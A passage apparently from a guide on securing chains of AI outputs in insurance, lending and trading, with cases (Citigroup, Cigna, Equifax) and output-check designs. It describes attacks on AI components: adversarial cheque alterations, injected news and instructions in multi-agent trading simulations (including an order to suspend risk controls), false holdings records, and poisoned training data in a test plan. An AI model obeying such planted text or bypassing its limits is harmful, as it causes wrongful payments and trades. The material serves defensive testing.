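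A lender that buys credit scores sees only what it sends and what comes back, so it could not have known about Equifax's code change of 17 March. The trade press reported on 27 May, seven weeks after the fix, that Equifax was telling lenders about possible errors.

According to the CFPB, Equifax bought bankruptcy records from a vendor and did not meaningfully audit or test them, although court records were cheap and readily available. A firm that can't inspect a vendor's model can still compare a sample of the model's outputs with another source.

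### Confidence scores that disappear or mislead

Some models return a confidence score with each output. Suppose the motor insurer's component returns "2,400 euros, 61% confident", but the claims database only has a column for the amount. The software drops the 61% when it saves the claim, and every later system treats the amount as certain. This can happen by oversight, if a developer builds the database before anyone thinks of storing the score.

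Keeping the model's confidence score helps when a case is unclear. Many firms send such cases to people, and a lending case study by HIIG, a German internet research institute, calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. But the score doesn't help when an altered photo produces a wrong answer with a high score, as in the panda experiment.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket of shares

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how each of the many checks at Citigroup's London trading firm performed on the same wrong value. On 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

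| Check, in order | What happened |
|---|---|
| Value field on the order screen | An outside price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000 |
| Hard limits on each share order | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Warnings the trader could override | The trader overrode them all; 711 messages appeared in one window that showed 18 at a time |
| Final confirmation, showing about $196 billion | The trader clicked OK |
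| Entry to the trading system | Stopped seven orders worth $7 billion because of missing data or closed markets |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Staff monitoring | Nobody escalated the alerts before the trader cancelled |
| Separate risk system | The trader saw an unexpected position and cancelled the order |

The first row shows how error handling can turn a missing value into a plausible one. The trader expected to see a sale of 58 million and saw that number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this field. The missing feed also disabled a warning about the size of the whole basket, so the trader saw a message that the value could not be found and was able to continue. Both checks failed open, while the trading system failed closed when it blocked orders with missing data.

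Automatic stops prevented or suspended 94% of the order by value, but the warnings and the confirmation stopped none of it. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, 24 times the intended amount, and lost $48 million. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

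The limits that worked were also very loose. The trader's intended order would have averaged about $166,000 per stock, while the hard limit was $2 billion per stock, about 12,000 times as much. Citigroup's New York desk had a $4 billion limit on the whole basket, which would have cancelled the entire order, but the London desk had no such limit. Another control suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the incident.

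The people watching the trades had little chance of making up for this. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it normally watched client orders. While prices were falling, that desk was answering clients' questions about the market and didn't realise that Citigroup was involved. A second team's system filtered out all but eight of the 284 alerts about large orders, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

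### The cost of checking, and Cigna's bulk denials

Firms leave many outputs unchecked because checking costs more than the errors they expect to find. If a claims handler costs the motor insurer 20 euros per claim, reviewing all 60,000 automatic payments would cost 1.2 million euros a year. Ordinary overpayments come to 90,000 euros and the fraud ring takes another 100,000, so perfect reviewers would save only 190,000. On these figures, the insurer is right not to review every claim by hand. It knows the ordinary error rate from past samples, but it can't rely on past fraud losses in the same way because the attacker decides how large they become.

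Checking outputs also causes delay, which matters in lending as well as trading because a loan applicant may go to a lender that answers faster. When volumes are high, a firm may keep human reviewers but give them very little time for each case. The best-known example in insurance is the health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica, a US investigative news outlet, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed off on the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor described approving 50 denials at a time in 10 seconds.

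At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, but at five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. Former executives said that a normal denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had previously paid many cheap claims without reviewing them. The new process denied such claims instead, and according to the former employees, these denials weren't checked either.

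Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says the process matches codes without using algorithms or AI. According to Cigna, the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. Cigna says the review does not withhold care because it takes place after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, but its statement gives no figure for how long they spend on them.

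The dispute over the word "algorithm" matters little for securing a chain, because if the doctors worked as ProPublica describes, they would have signed a wrong result from a sophisticated model just as quickly as one from a table of codes. A firm can check its own records for the same problem by dividing reviewers' time by the number of cases they decide.

Short reviews also miss errors where no AI is involved. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases that a Los Angeles court had decided against defendants who did not respond. In 4% of them, major defects should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10% the court should have awarded less. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, while the trained law students who re-examined the files needed 14.

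### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Unchecked outputs do more harm the longer a firm takes to learn which ones were wrong. A borrower, for example, may take months to default. If a lender approves 1,000 loans a month and needs six months to see a rise in defaults, it will have approved 6,000 loans before it has any reason to investigate.

Some errors never produce an outcome that would reveal them. A lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. A customer whom the motor insurer underpays will probably complain, but one it overpays won't, and attackers want overpayments. Complaints therefore reveal only underpayments, and not many of them. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a denial from its code-matching process, according to ProPublica.

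Appeals are a poor guide to the denials that nobody appeals. ProPublica, citing a congressional inquiry, reported on a different Cigna process, requests for advance approval under its Medicare Advantage plans. Policyholders appealed about one in five denials, and about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% rate cannot be applied to all denials, but the lack of an appeal does not prove that a denial was right.

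### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Reviewers with enough time often disagree with an AI. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese small-business lender where loan officers interview each applicant for about half an hour after the model makes its recommendation. The model had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans the officers approved in 2024. The officers were clearly not simply accepting its advice, though the lender had brought them in because the model rejected too many applicants.

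The officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent on average, and the median effect was close to zero. Officers did better when they used information the model lacked, such as a borrower's family support. They did worse on complex applications, during peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. The study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any bad loans that the model recommended and officers rejected.

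A high rate of disagreement is weak evidence that reviewers disagree with the right outputs. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, gave 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations about hiring or lending. Some recommendations came from a fair AI and some from a biased one, and participants followed 55% of each. The Commission's summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

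To judge its reviewers, a firm needs to know both how many wrong outputs they catch and how many correct ones they challenge. *EduPanel* (2026) measured both by planting errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and challenged 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but 40% of those in which it missed something. Even when they recognised a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

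Those rates may not apply to insurance claims, but they show what a firm could expect from reviewers of similar skill. If 1% of the 40,000 claims that go to the motor insurer's handlers had a wrong amount, handlers working at those rates would catch 176 of the 400 errors and challenge 3,960 correct amounts. Only about one challenge in 24 would be justified, so handlers may stop making them.

Showing people an AI's reasons can make their objections more accurate. In Tian Lu's field experiment on loan decisions, which Lu describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), some evaluators could see the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. They did not disagree with it much more often than the other evaluators, but they chose better when to disagree, mainly by noticing when the factors contradicted each other. The improvement came from a small number of corrected cases, and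 evaluators who disagreed too much made decisions worse.

In the Los Angeles study, the AI cited passages in the court file for each recommendation, so the law students who used it could check it against the evidence. They were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students who worked alone. Citations would help much less if an attacker had forged the evidence, because a claims handler who followed a citation to a false repair estimate would find the same false amount there.

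Reviewers also need a reason to check the AI's output. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acting as lenders wanted the AI's risk predictions but avoided its explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment. Many participants apparently preferred not to know whether the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, which the explanations could reveal.

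Sometimes the customer is the only person who reviews an AI's output. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to invest a hypothetical pension, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios, and adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. At that rate, an attacker who raised the recommended share of risky funds by 30 percentage points would raise the share in customers' portfolios by about 11 points. The participants followed the advice in part instead of checking it, so part of any error would reach their portfolios.

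None of these experiments included an attacker who chose the errors. Real attackers will prefer errors that reviewers tend to miss, so catch rates would probably be lower than those for ordinary mistakes.

### Errors that pass from one program to the next

A chain with several checks looks safer than one with a single check. If check i catches a share cᵢ of wrong values, and the checks fail independently, the share that passes all n of them is

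(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − cₙ)

Three checks that each catch 44% of errors would together let through 18% if they worked independently. But if all three rely on the same document, they may miss the same errors, and then 56% get through, as with one check. Equifax's scoring models and the lenders' approval rules were separate programs run by separate companies, but all depended on the same wrong date.

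A language model may also treat another program's conclusion as evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether a model looking for security flaws in code relies too heavily on a scanning program's assurance that the code is safe. It also tries remedies borrowed from research on people, such as making the model commit to an answer before it sees the scanner's result. A bank could run the same kind of test on a model that reviews another model's credit memo, comparing its verdicts with and without the first model's conclusion. If the verdict changes, the reviewing model is not an independent check.

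An error can also pass through every step of a chain without causing a wrong action, if the last step has something to compare it with. This usually happened in the star layout of Wang and Saxena's trading simulation.

### How common unchecked acceptance is

Zeng and colleagues claim that people have few opportunities to oversee the steps that financial models trigger, but they do not measure this. The three documented failures cannot show how common unchecked acceptance is either, because regulators and journalists write about the checks that failed, and usually nobody outside the firm hears when a limit stops a bad payment.

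Finance has long relied on three controls that could stop a wrong output:

- Limits stop values that are too large, as they did for more than half of Citigroup's order. They do nothing about a wrong value below the limit, and an attacker can learn where the limit is by trying.
- Reconciliation compares two records of the same transaction. It catches a payment that differs from the approved amount. If the AI's amount was the source of both records, they will agree on the wrong figure. The Citigroup trader found the error through a similar comparison, because the risk system calculated the position from actual trades and the trader knew what it should have been.
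- Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree. It works well against one dishonest or careless employee. If both see the same AI amount and neither opens the photos, the second signature adds little.

Citigroup's case gives amounts for the limits, but only for one morning. None of the cases and experiments above measures how often reconciliation or two-person approval stops a wrong AI output, or what share of a bank's wrong outputs leads to an action. They support the claim that a wrong but plausible value within the limits is likely to pass wherever no later step has independent information about it, but not the broader claim that acceptance is common. The number of such places depends on a firm's systems, and the firm can find them by tracing a value through them.

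### Following one false value

The trace needs a test copy of the chain, or at least the people who know each part of it and an afternoon.

1. Choose a value that is wrong but plausible. It should have the right format, fall within every limit and carry high confidence.
2. Put it in at the component's output. This avoids having to design an attack, and the result applies whatever caused the error.
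3. List everything that reads the value, using access logs as well as design documents.
4. At each point, write down what the system or person compares the value with, and where that comparison figure came from. If it came from the same AI output or the same document, the comparison doesn't count.
5. Remove the comparison figure and see whether the case stops or continues.
6. Mark the first point that could reject the value, and note whether it comes before or after the action that is hard to undo.

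For the motor insurer, with 2,400 euros in place of 400, the trace might look like this:

| Point in the chain | What it compares the amount with | Could it reject 2,400 euros? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims database | The required format | No |
| Automatic payment rule | The 2,500-euro limit | No |
| Payment system | Nothing; it checks the policy and bank account | No |
| Accounts reconciliation | The amount in the claims database | No, because both figures came from the AI |
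| Random audit | An expert's own assessment of the damage | Yes, but after payment and for only 5% of claims |

In the trace above, the first check that could reject the false amount happens after the money has been paid, so the insurer needs an independent check of the amount between the component and the payment system. The insurer should also repeat the trace with an amount that is too low and with a missing fraud alert, since later systems would have no alert to examine.

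## Placing checks between the model and the action

The motor insurer can place several kinds of output check between its AI component and its payment system. They range from a line of code to review by an employee, and each stops different attacks.

Suppose a policyholder claims for a damaged rear bumper that would cost 900 euros to repair, but an altered estimate makes the model read 2,300. The table lists seven kinds of check, roughly from least to most expensive. Caps and delays come last because they act on the payment itself, and their main drawback is that some honest customers wait longer.

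| Check | What it catches | What it misses | If the check cannot run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Empty fields; text or instructions where a number belongs | Any wrong number | Stop the claim |
| Range | Amounts of 2,500 euros or more | Wrong amounts below the limit | Stop the claim |
| Consistency with other fields | A total that does not match the listed work or the car | An estimate that the attacker has altered throughout | Refer to a handler |
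| Recomputation from an independent source | A false price or total, whatever caused it | A false list of damaged parts | Use a recent copy of the source, or refer |
| Second model | Errors that only the first model makes | Errors that both models make | Refer to a handler |
| Person | Odd cases and evidence that does not fit together | Good forgeries, and errors missed in a hurry | Let the claim wait |
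| Cap or delay on payment | Large or repeated losses, whatever caused them | Losses that stay below the cap | Stop automatic payments |

### Format, range and consistency

The false 2,300 is a valid number below 2,500, so it passes the format and range checks. The format check is still useful, because a component that can return only a number can't pass a link or a hidden instruction to the next program.

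The insurer could set a tighter range for each type of damage. If 99% of genuine bumper repairs cost less than 1,800 euros, a limit of 1,800 euros would catch the false amount and refer one genuine bumper claim in 100. An attacker who discovers the limit can claim 1,750 euros and still gain 850 euros.

A consistency check compares the amount with other facts in the claim. If the estimate lists 380 euros for the bumper, 100 for paint and 420 for labour, adding them gives 900 and exposes a false total. But an attacker who can edit the whole document will also add 1,400 euros of labour to make the sum match. Facts from the insurer's own policy file, such as the car's model and age, are harder to falsify. The check should fail closed when a field is missing, since otherwise the attacker could avoid it by leaving out the list of work.

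### Recomputing the price

For a stronger check, the component also returns the list of work, and ordinary software prices it from a licensed catalogue of parts and labour times that neither the claimant nor the garage can edit. The bumper comes to 380 euros, paint to 100 and five hours of labour to 420, for a total of 900. The component's figure of 2,300 euros is more than two and a half times that total, so the software refers the claim to a handler.

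The component's own parts library would be a poor source for this check, because a false price in it could appear on both sides of the comparison.

Honest garages charge different prices, so the insurer has to allow some difference. With a tolerance of 25%, it would pay up to 1,125 euros for this repair. A fraud ring that knew the tolerance could gain 225 euros per claim, or 11,250 on 50 such claims, compared with 70,000 without the check. If 5% of honest estimates exceed the tolerance, handlers receive 3,000 more claims a year. Reviewing them at 20 euros each costs 60,000 euros, a twentieth of the cost of reviewing every automatic payment. The insurer could also pay the 900 euros immediately and refer only the remaining 1,400, so that honest customers wait for only part of their money.

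The catalogue contains prices but no information about the accident. If an altered photo causes the component to list a broken headlamp and a bent boot lid, the software will price those repairs correctly even though the damage doesn't exist. To catch this, the insurer needs separate evidence of the damage, such as the other driver's claim or an invoice that the parts supplier sends directly. Without such evidence, the insurer can reduce the maximum amount it pays automatically.

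### Cheques that misled two readers

A cheque states its amount in figures and in words. US cheque software reads the two with separate models and flags the cheque if the readings differ. This works very well against random errors. If each model misreads 1% of cheques and is equally likely to return any of 100 wrong amounts, both will return the same wrong amount on one cheque in a million.

Balkanski, Chase and colleagues tested this check against deliberate evasion in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020). They licensed software from companies that supply most of the major US banks and altered images of 111 cheques. Both models misread 19 of them (17.1%) as the same wrong amount. In one case, both read $401 as $701 with at least 80% confidence. Both models were at least 50% confident in about three-quarters of the successful attacks, so a rule that referred low-confidence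 cheques for review might have missed many of them.

The attack is an optimisation problem:

choose x′ and t to maximise F_C(x′)_t + F_L(x′)_t

Here, x′ is the altered image and t is a wrong amount. F_C and F_L are the confidence that the figures model and the words model, respectively, give to t. The attacker may change only a limited number of pixels, and both models must rank t first. The one-in-a-million calculation assumed that each model picks its wrong amount at random, but the attacker looks for an amount that both will accept. Both amounts are on the same image, so the attacker can also edit everything either model reads.

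The second model still made the attack harder. Balkanski's team also built a model that reads only handwritten figures, and the same method fooled it almost every time. The comparison with 17.1% is rough, because the team's model was a research model and not the banks' software.

The researchers could see the software's confidence scores and query it freely, which a criminal might not be able to do. The high-confidence successes took an average of about 1,600 queries to the figures model and 8,800 to the words model, so a criminal without a copy of the software would have to deposit the same cheque thousands of times. The researchers also submitted image files directly. A bank's app can make the attack harder by verifying that a picture came from the phone's camera.

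The experiment is six years old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on current cheque software, so the 17.1% is not an estimate for today's banks. Later research has turned to models that read whole documents. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) describes small changes to an invoice that make two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, give an answer the attacker chose. It warns that an AI agent could then authorise an unwanted payment. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only the text that a document reader returns, and says that no earlier attack under that restriction was known. Hiding confidence scores therefore removes information that earlier attacks relied on, but it may not stop newer ones.

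A bank gets better protection by comparing the cheque with a separate record. For example, a business customer can send the bank a list of the cheques it has written, and the bank can check the amount against that list.

### Altered claims that passed a fraud model

Insurers may also run a fraud model as another output check before paying. *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) reports that altered claims passed two such models 99% of the time. The attack trains a neural network to turn random numbers into claim records, using a fraud model's outputs to learn which records pass.

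The 99% depends on assumptions that would rarely hold at an insurer:

- The researchers used a public dataset of only 1,000 records. Despite the paper's title, its fields include the amount of the vehicle claim, so it seems to cover motor insurance.
- A record made from random numbers describes no real accident. Pang and Li call these records fraudulent, but no loss or document exists that could show whether the model was wrong to pass them.
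- They describe no test of whether the fields fit together or match the policy file. The models relied partly on the customer's postcode and the policy's liability limit, which an insurer already has on file and a claimant can't easily change.
- They measured success by batches of records, so the 99% is not a share of individual claims.
- The attacker sees the model's answer to every attempt. A real claimant learns only whether the insurer pays, and leaves a record of each claim.

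The fraud models were also weak before any attack, classifying 75% and about 81% of ordinary records correctly. Adding random noise reduced the better model's accuracy to 7%. If random noise is enough to make a model fail, the success of a sophisticated attack on it is weak evidence about stronger models.

The study supports the conclusion that a fraud model is a poor last check if attackers can try inputs freely and see the results. It does not show that 99% of fraudulent claims would pass at a real insurer. The earlier simulation with real Italian bank transfers is better evidence that attackers can evade fraud models. An insurer can make evasion harder by hiding the fraud score, taking as many fields as possible from its own files, and limiting repeated claims.

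### When a second language model is a real check

Having a second language model read the same estimate costs little, but how much it helps depends on how often the second model is also wrong when the first is. Both models are wrong on the same estimate more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the nine models were worth:

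n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here, k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. At the same φ, two models count as 1.44 votes, and adding more models never raises the total above about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the questions, but 9% of those answers were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the vote.

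People disagree about some of Kohli's questions, so some of the errors are matters of opinion. But models also share errors on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

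Suppose the insurer uses two models, and each misreads 40 of 1,000 estimates. If their errors were unrelated, both would misread the same estimate about 2 times. With the correlation Kohli measured, this would happen about 17 times, and comparing the models' answers could reveal those errors only when the two wrong amounts differed.

Buying the second model from another developer helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they come from the same company or have the same architecture. But more accurate models also share more errors, so replacing both models with better ones may reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

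Adding more models can't solve this completely. If all of them are wrong on a share β of cases, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured β across 67 models. β was close to zero on multiple-choice questions but higher on open-ended ones. On the open-ended questions, estimates of β based on the correlation between pairs of models were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low. Reading an amount from an invoice is open-ended, so the insurer should count directly how often all its models fail on the same document.

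These studies cover ordinary mistakes, not deliberate manipulation. A forged estimate gives both models the same false figures, and one hidden instruction may work on both. A second model works as a check if it has evidence the attacker can't create or change, answers before it sees the first model's conclusion, and has caught planted errors in the insurer's own tests.

Giving the two models separate inputs helps even when the claimant supplies both. If one model reads only the estimate and the other lists the damaged parts from the photos, the attacker has to alter both inputs consistently. This is harder than altering one, but the cheque attack shows that it is possible. The insurer should therefore stop a payment when the models disagree, but never raise the payment limit because they agree.

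### Votes and the final decision-maker

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested checks inside a simulated trading system of several language-model agents. Analysts read prices, news and social media, researchers debate, a trader proposes an action, and a risk manager makes the final decision. The tests covered Bitcoin and four large US stocks on 61 trading days in early 2026, and the main tests used GPT-4.1, an older model.

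The attacker wanted the system either to buy or to sell, and the table includes only days when the system would otherwise have done something else. The attacker could only publish material for the system to read in the first two rows, but could change what an agent inside the system was told in the others.

| What the attacker changed | Success when the goal was a sale | Success when the goal was a purchase |
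|---|---|---|
| News articles (10% of them) | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media posts (10% of them) | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| One researcher's instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| The trader's instructions | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| The risk manager's input | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The risk manager was supposed to be the last safeguard, but it also made the final decision, so an attacker who controlled it could ignore the other agents' conclusions. The figures show the danger of letting one model both apply the limits and make the decision. They don't show that risk managers are easier to fool than traders, because the attack on the risk manager also used an explicit order to suspend the risk controls. The insurer should put its cap in the payment software, where no text that a model reads can change it.

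Na's team also replaced the final decision-maker with a majority vote among three analysts. False news then produced a sale on only 0.7% of days but a purchase on 44.2%. The system leaned towards buying, and on 44.6% of the days at least one honest analyst already wanted to buy. With three voters, the attack succeeds if

c + h ≥ 2

where c is the number of misled analysts who vote for the attacker's choice and h is the number of honest ones who do so anyway. When no honest analyst agrees with the attacker, one misled analyst loses the vote. When one honest analyst does, the misled one completes the majority. Misleading two of the three raised the success rate for purchases from 44.2% to 68.7%. Two votes are enough on their own, but the false material did not always persuade both analysts.

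Dividing the work among several agents still helped on average. When the goal was a purchase, attacks on a single GPT-4.1 agent succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with 29.1% to 48.1% for the four multi-agent layouts. With Qwen3 as the model, the success rate fell less, from 87.9% to between 60.1% and 82.2%. A firm therefore cannot assume that its own system would match the low rate for the star layout in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

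The attack on the risk manager changed 97.2% of decisions overall, but the typical change had no effect on the value of a simulated $100,000 account, and the average loss was $43 per attempt. The account's rules limited the damage after the agents had failed. It could not bet on falling prices, so an order to sell a stock it did not own did nothing.

### When to involve a person

Human review is worth the 20 euros when the reviewer can use evidence that the models lack. For the bumper claim, the handler can look at the photos, compare the estimate with the catalogue and call the garage. The phone number should come from the insurer's own records, because an attacker who altered the estimate may also have changed the number printed on it.

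The handler should write down an amount before seeing the AI's. Experts in an earlier experiment caught fewer than half of the errors planted in an AI's work, so the review should supplement the cap on payments, not replace it. The catalogue check adds 3,000 claims to the handlers' usual 40,000, or 7.5% more work. If the insurer doesn't provide staff for this, reviews will get shorter and catch less.

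When no handler is free, the claim should wait. A system that approves any claim left unanswered for 48 hours fails open, and an attacker could exploit it by filling the queue.

### Limits on the payment itself

A cap on each claim limits the loss from one false amount but not the total loss from many. Suppose a fraud ring submits 50 claims in a month through one garage, each worth 900 euros but read by the model as 2,300. Every claim is below the 2,500 cap, so the insurer pays 115,000 euros, of which 70,000 is overpayment.

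If 3,000 garages share the 60,000 automatic claims evenly, each submits 20 a year. At 900 euros per claim, that is about 1,500 euros a month. The insurer could therefore allow each garage 6,000 euros of automatic payments a month, four times the usual amount. The ring would receive two automatic payments, which would overpay it by 2,800 euros in total, and a third would exceed the cap. The remaining 48 claims would go to a handler, who would see that a garage that normally sends one or two claims a month had sent 50.

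The ring can still submit two claims a month and overcharge by 33,600 euros in a year, or spread its 50 claims over 25 garages. The insurer should therefore apply similar caps to each bank account and to newly registered garages as a group. Large garages need higher caps, but an employee should approve each increase. If the cap rose automatically with past payments, the ring could raise it by submitting more claims.

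Delaying a payment helps only if the insurer uses the time to verify it. For example, when a garage changes its bank account, the insurer can hold the next payment for two days and confirm the change by telephone.

Caps also depend on an accurate record of what the firm has already done. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested trading agents with $5,000 each in a simulation using one month of historical prices. An agent that followed a fixed procedure gained 0.9% without an attack. The researchers then made it appear to the agent that it always held a certain stock, while a separate file kept the correct record of its trades.

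The agent kept selling a stock it no longer owned. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later, so each sale increased the agent's bet that the price would fall. The price rose instead, and the account lost 61%. Its cash balance went up with each sale, so a check of cash alone would have shown a gain. Under a fake-news attack, the same type of agent gained 5.8% over the month.

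One month of trading without fees can't show how often this would happen or how large a typical loss would be. The attack depended on the agent having false information about its holdings, so software that compared each order with the true record would have exposed the mismatch at once. Yan and colleagues call for this kind of verification. A cap on total exposure would also have limited the loss, because the agent's positions averaged more than six times its capital. At the motor insurer, the payment system should likewise total a garage's payments from its own ledger and never accept a total from the AI component.

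### Trading controls as a precedent

Securities regulators have required checks outside the trading algorithm for more than a decade. US Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), applies to brokers that trade directly on a market or give customers access to one. The broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size is unreasonable, either individually or over a short period. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, even when the order comes from a customer's software. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

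The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets similar rules for algorithmic trading. Firms must block orders that are too large or outside set price limits, as well as excessive numbers of messages. If an algorithm repeats a trade more than a set number of times, the system must disable the algorithm until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also compare their own trading records with those of exchanges, brokers and other outside parties.

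A firm may release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk department must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. Hard blocks are mandatory, and traders may not override them or avoid them by splitting an order. Soft blocks warn the trader at a lower threshold. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as re-entering the order details.

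These controls work without any knowledge of how the algorithm reached its decision, so they apply equally to a simple formula and a manipulated language model. The rules do not cover insurance claims or loans, but the motor insurer can adapt most of them:

| Control in trading | Equivalent at the motor insurer |
|---|---|
| Maximum order value | Cap on each automatic claim payment |
| Price limits | Comparison with the repair catalogue |
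| Limits per customer and over a short period | Monthly caps per garage and bank account |
| Rejection of duplicate orders | Search for earlier claims on the same damage |
| Shutdown after repeated trades | No automatic payments to a garage over its cap until an employee allows them again |
| Comparison with outside records | Comparison with the parts supplier's invoices |

The price comparison takes more work for an insurer than for a trading firm. Software can look up a stock's market price, but someone has to establish what repairs a damaged bumper needs before they can be priced. But an insurer usually has days to make the comparison, while a trading firm may have less than a second.

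Required controls can still be weak, as Citigroup's loose limits showed. ESMA reviewed pre-trade controls with national regulators in 2024 and found that most firms had them, but practices were "often divergent and not always robust". FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists similar failings. Some firms set unreasonable limits, excluded certain types of order from their controls, or relied on vendors' tools without understanding them. Others ran several separate controls but never looked at a customer's activity as a whole. A cap per claim leaves the same gap when there is no cap per garage.

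### What to do when a check cannot run

Failing closed is safer but creates work. On an average day, the insurer receives about 164 automatic claims, and its handlers decide 110 others. If the repair catalogue is unavailable for a day and every automatic claim goes to a handler, the handlers' workload more than doubles, at an extra cost of about 3,300 euros. A manager may then be tempted to switch the check off, which would give an attacker a reason to cause an outage.

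FINRA recommends choosing reference data that the firm can replace with another source if it is missing. The insurer could use yesterday's copy of the catalogue, since repair prices rarely change much overnight. If that copy is also unavailable, it could continue to pay claims below 300 euros, with a low cap on the daily total, and hold the rest. The software should record that the check did not run and must never fill in a missing price with zero or with the AI's own amount.

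A bank can't refer every card payment to staff when its fraud model stops responding, because customers are waiting at the till. It could approve payments below 50 euros, up to a total of 150 euros per card, and decline all others until the model is back. A thief could then take at most 150 euros from one card during the outage.

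## Testing the chain and meeting supervisors' requirements

Even if its output checks seem sound, the motor insurer can't know how often manipulated claims get past them until someone tests them with such claims. Supervisors have also begun to ask firms for evidence that their controls over AI are effective.

### Deciding what counts as a successful attack

The insurer should first write down the harmful result it wants to prevent, such as the payment system paying at least 100 euros more than a repair is worth. For a bank, the harmful result might be a loan above the applicant's limit or a transfer to an unapproved account.

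Testers then check the business database for that result by comparing the payment ledger before and after each attempt. The model's text is a poor substitute because an assistant may report that it has approved a claim which the payment software then blocks, or refuse a request after it has already called the payment tool. FinVault counted actions instead of words for the same reason.

Testers should also record whether the component's output changed. Suppose 40 of 200 altered estimates change the amount, but the ledger shows only six overpayments. The model is then easy to manipulate, and the later checks are preventing most of the overpayments. This would show the insurer that it shouldn't pay claims normally while the repair catalogue is down.

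The test needs a copy of the chain with the same model versions, limits and settings as the live one, and a dummy account to receive the payments. If a vendor supplies the model, the insurer may need the vendor's permission to attack it.

### Attacking through every channel

A test that covers only the chat window or the upload form will miss most of the places where an outsider can write. At the motor insurer, the plan could look like this:

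| Channel | What the testers change | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Damage photos | The image of a car whose repair cost an expert has already assessed | The ledger shows an overpayment of 100 euros or more |
| Repair estimate | The figures in some runs, hidden instructions in others | The same |
| Parts and repair library | One price on an outside page that the library copies | An overpayment on any claim involving that part |
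| Settled claims | A few inflated claims in a copy of the training store, followed by retraining | The new model overpays on claims from a trusted hold-out set |
| Vendor's base model | A version with a known fault, delivered as a normal update | The insurer releases it |

The planted material should look like the other material in its channel, because some models resist a false item only when the test labels it as an attack.

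Testers should also run the same claims without the adversarial changes. If the insurer overpays 1% of those, it would probably have overpaid about 1% of the attacked claims anyway.

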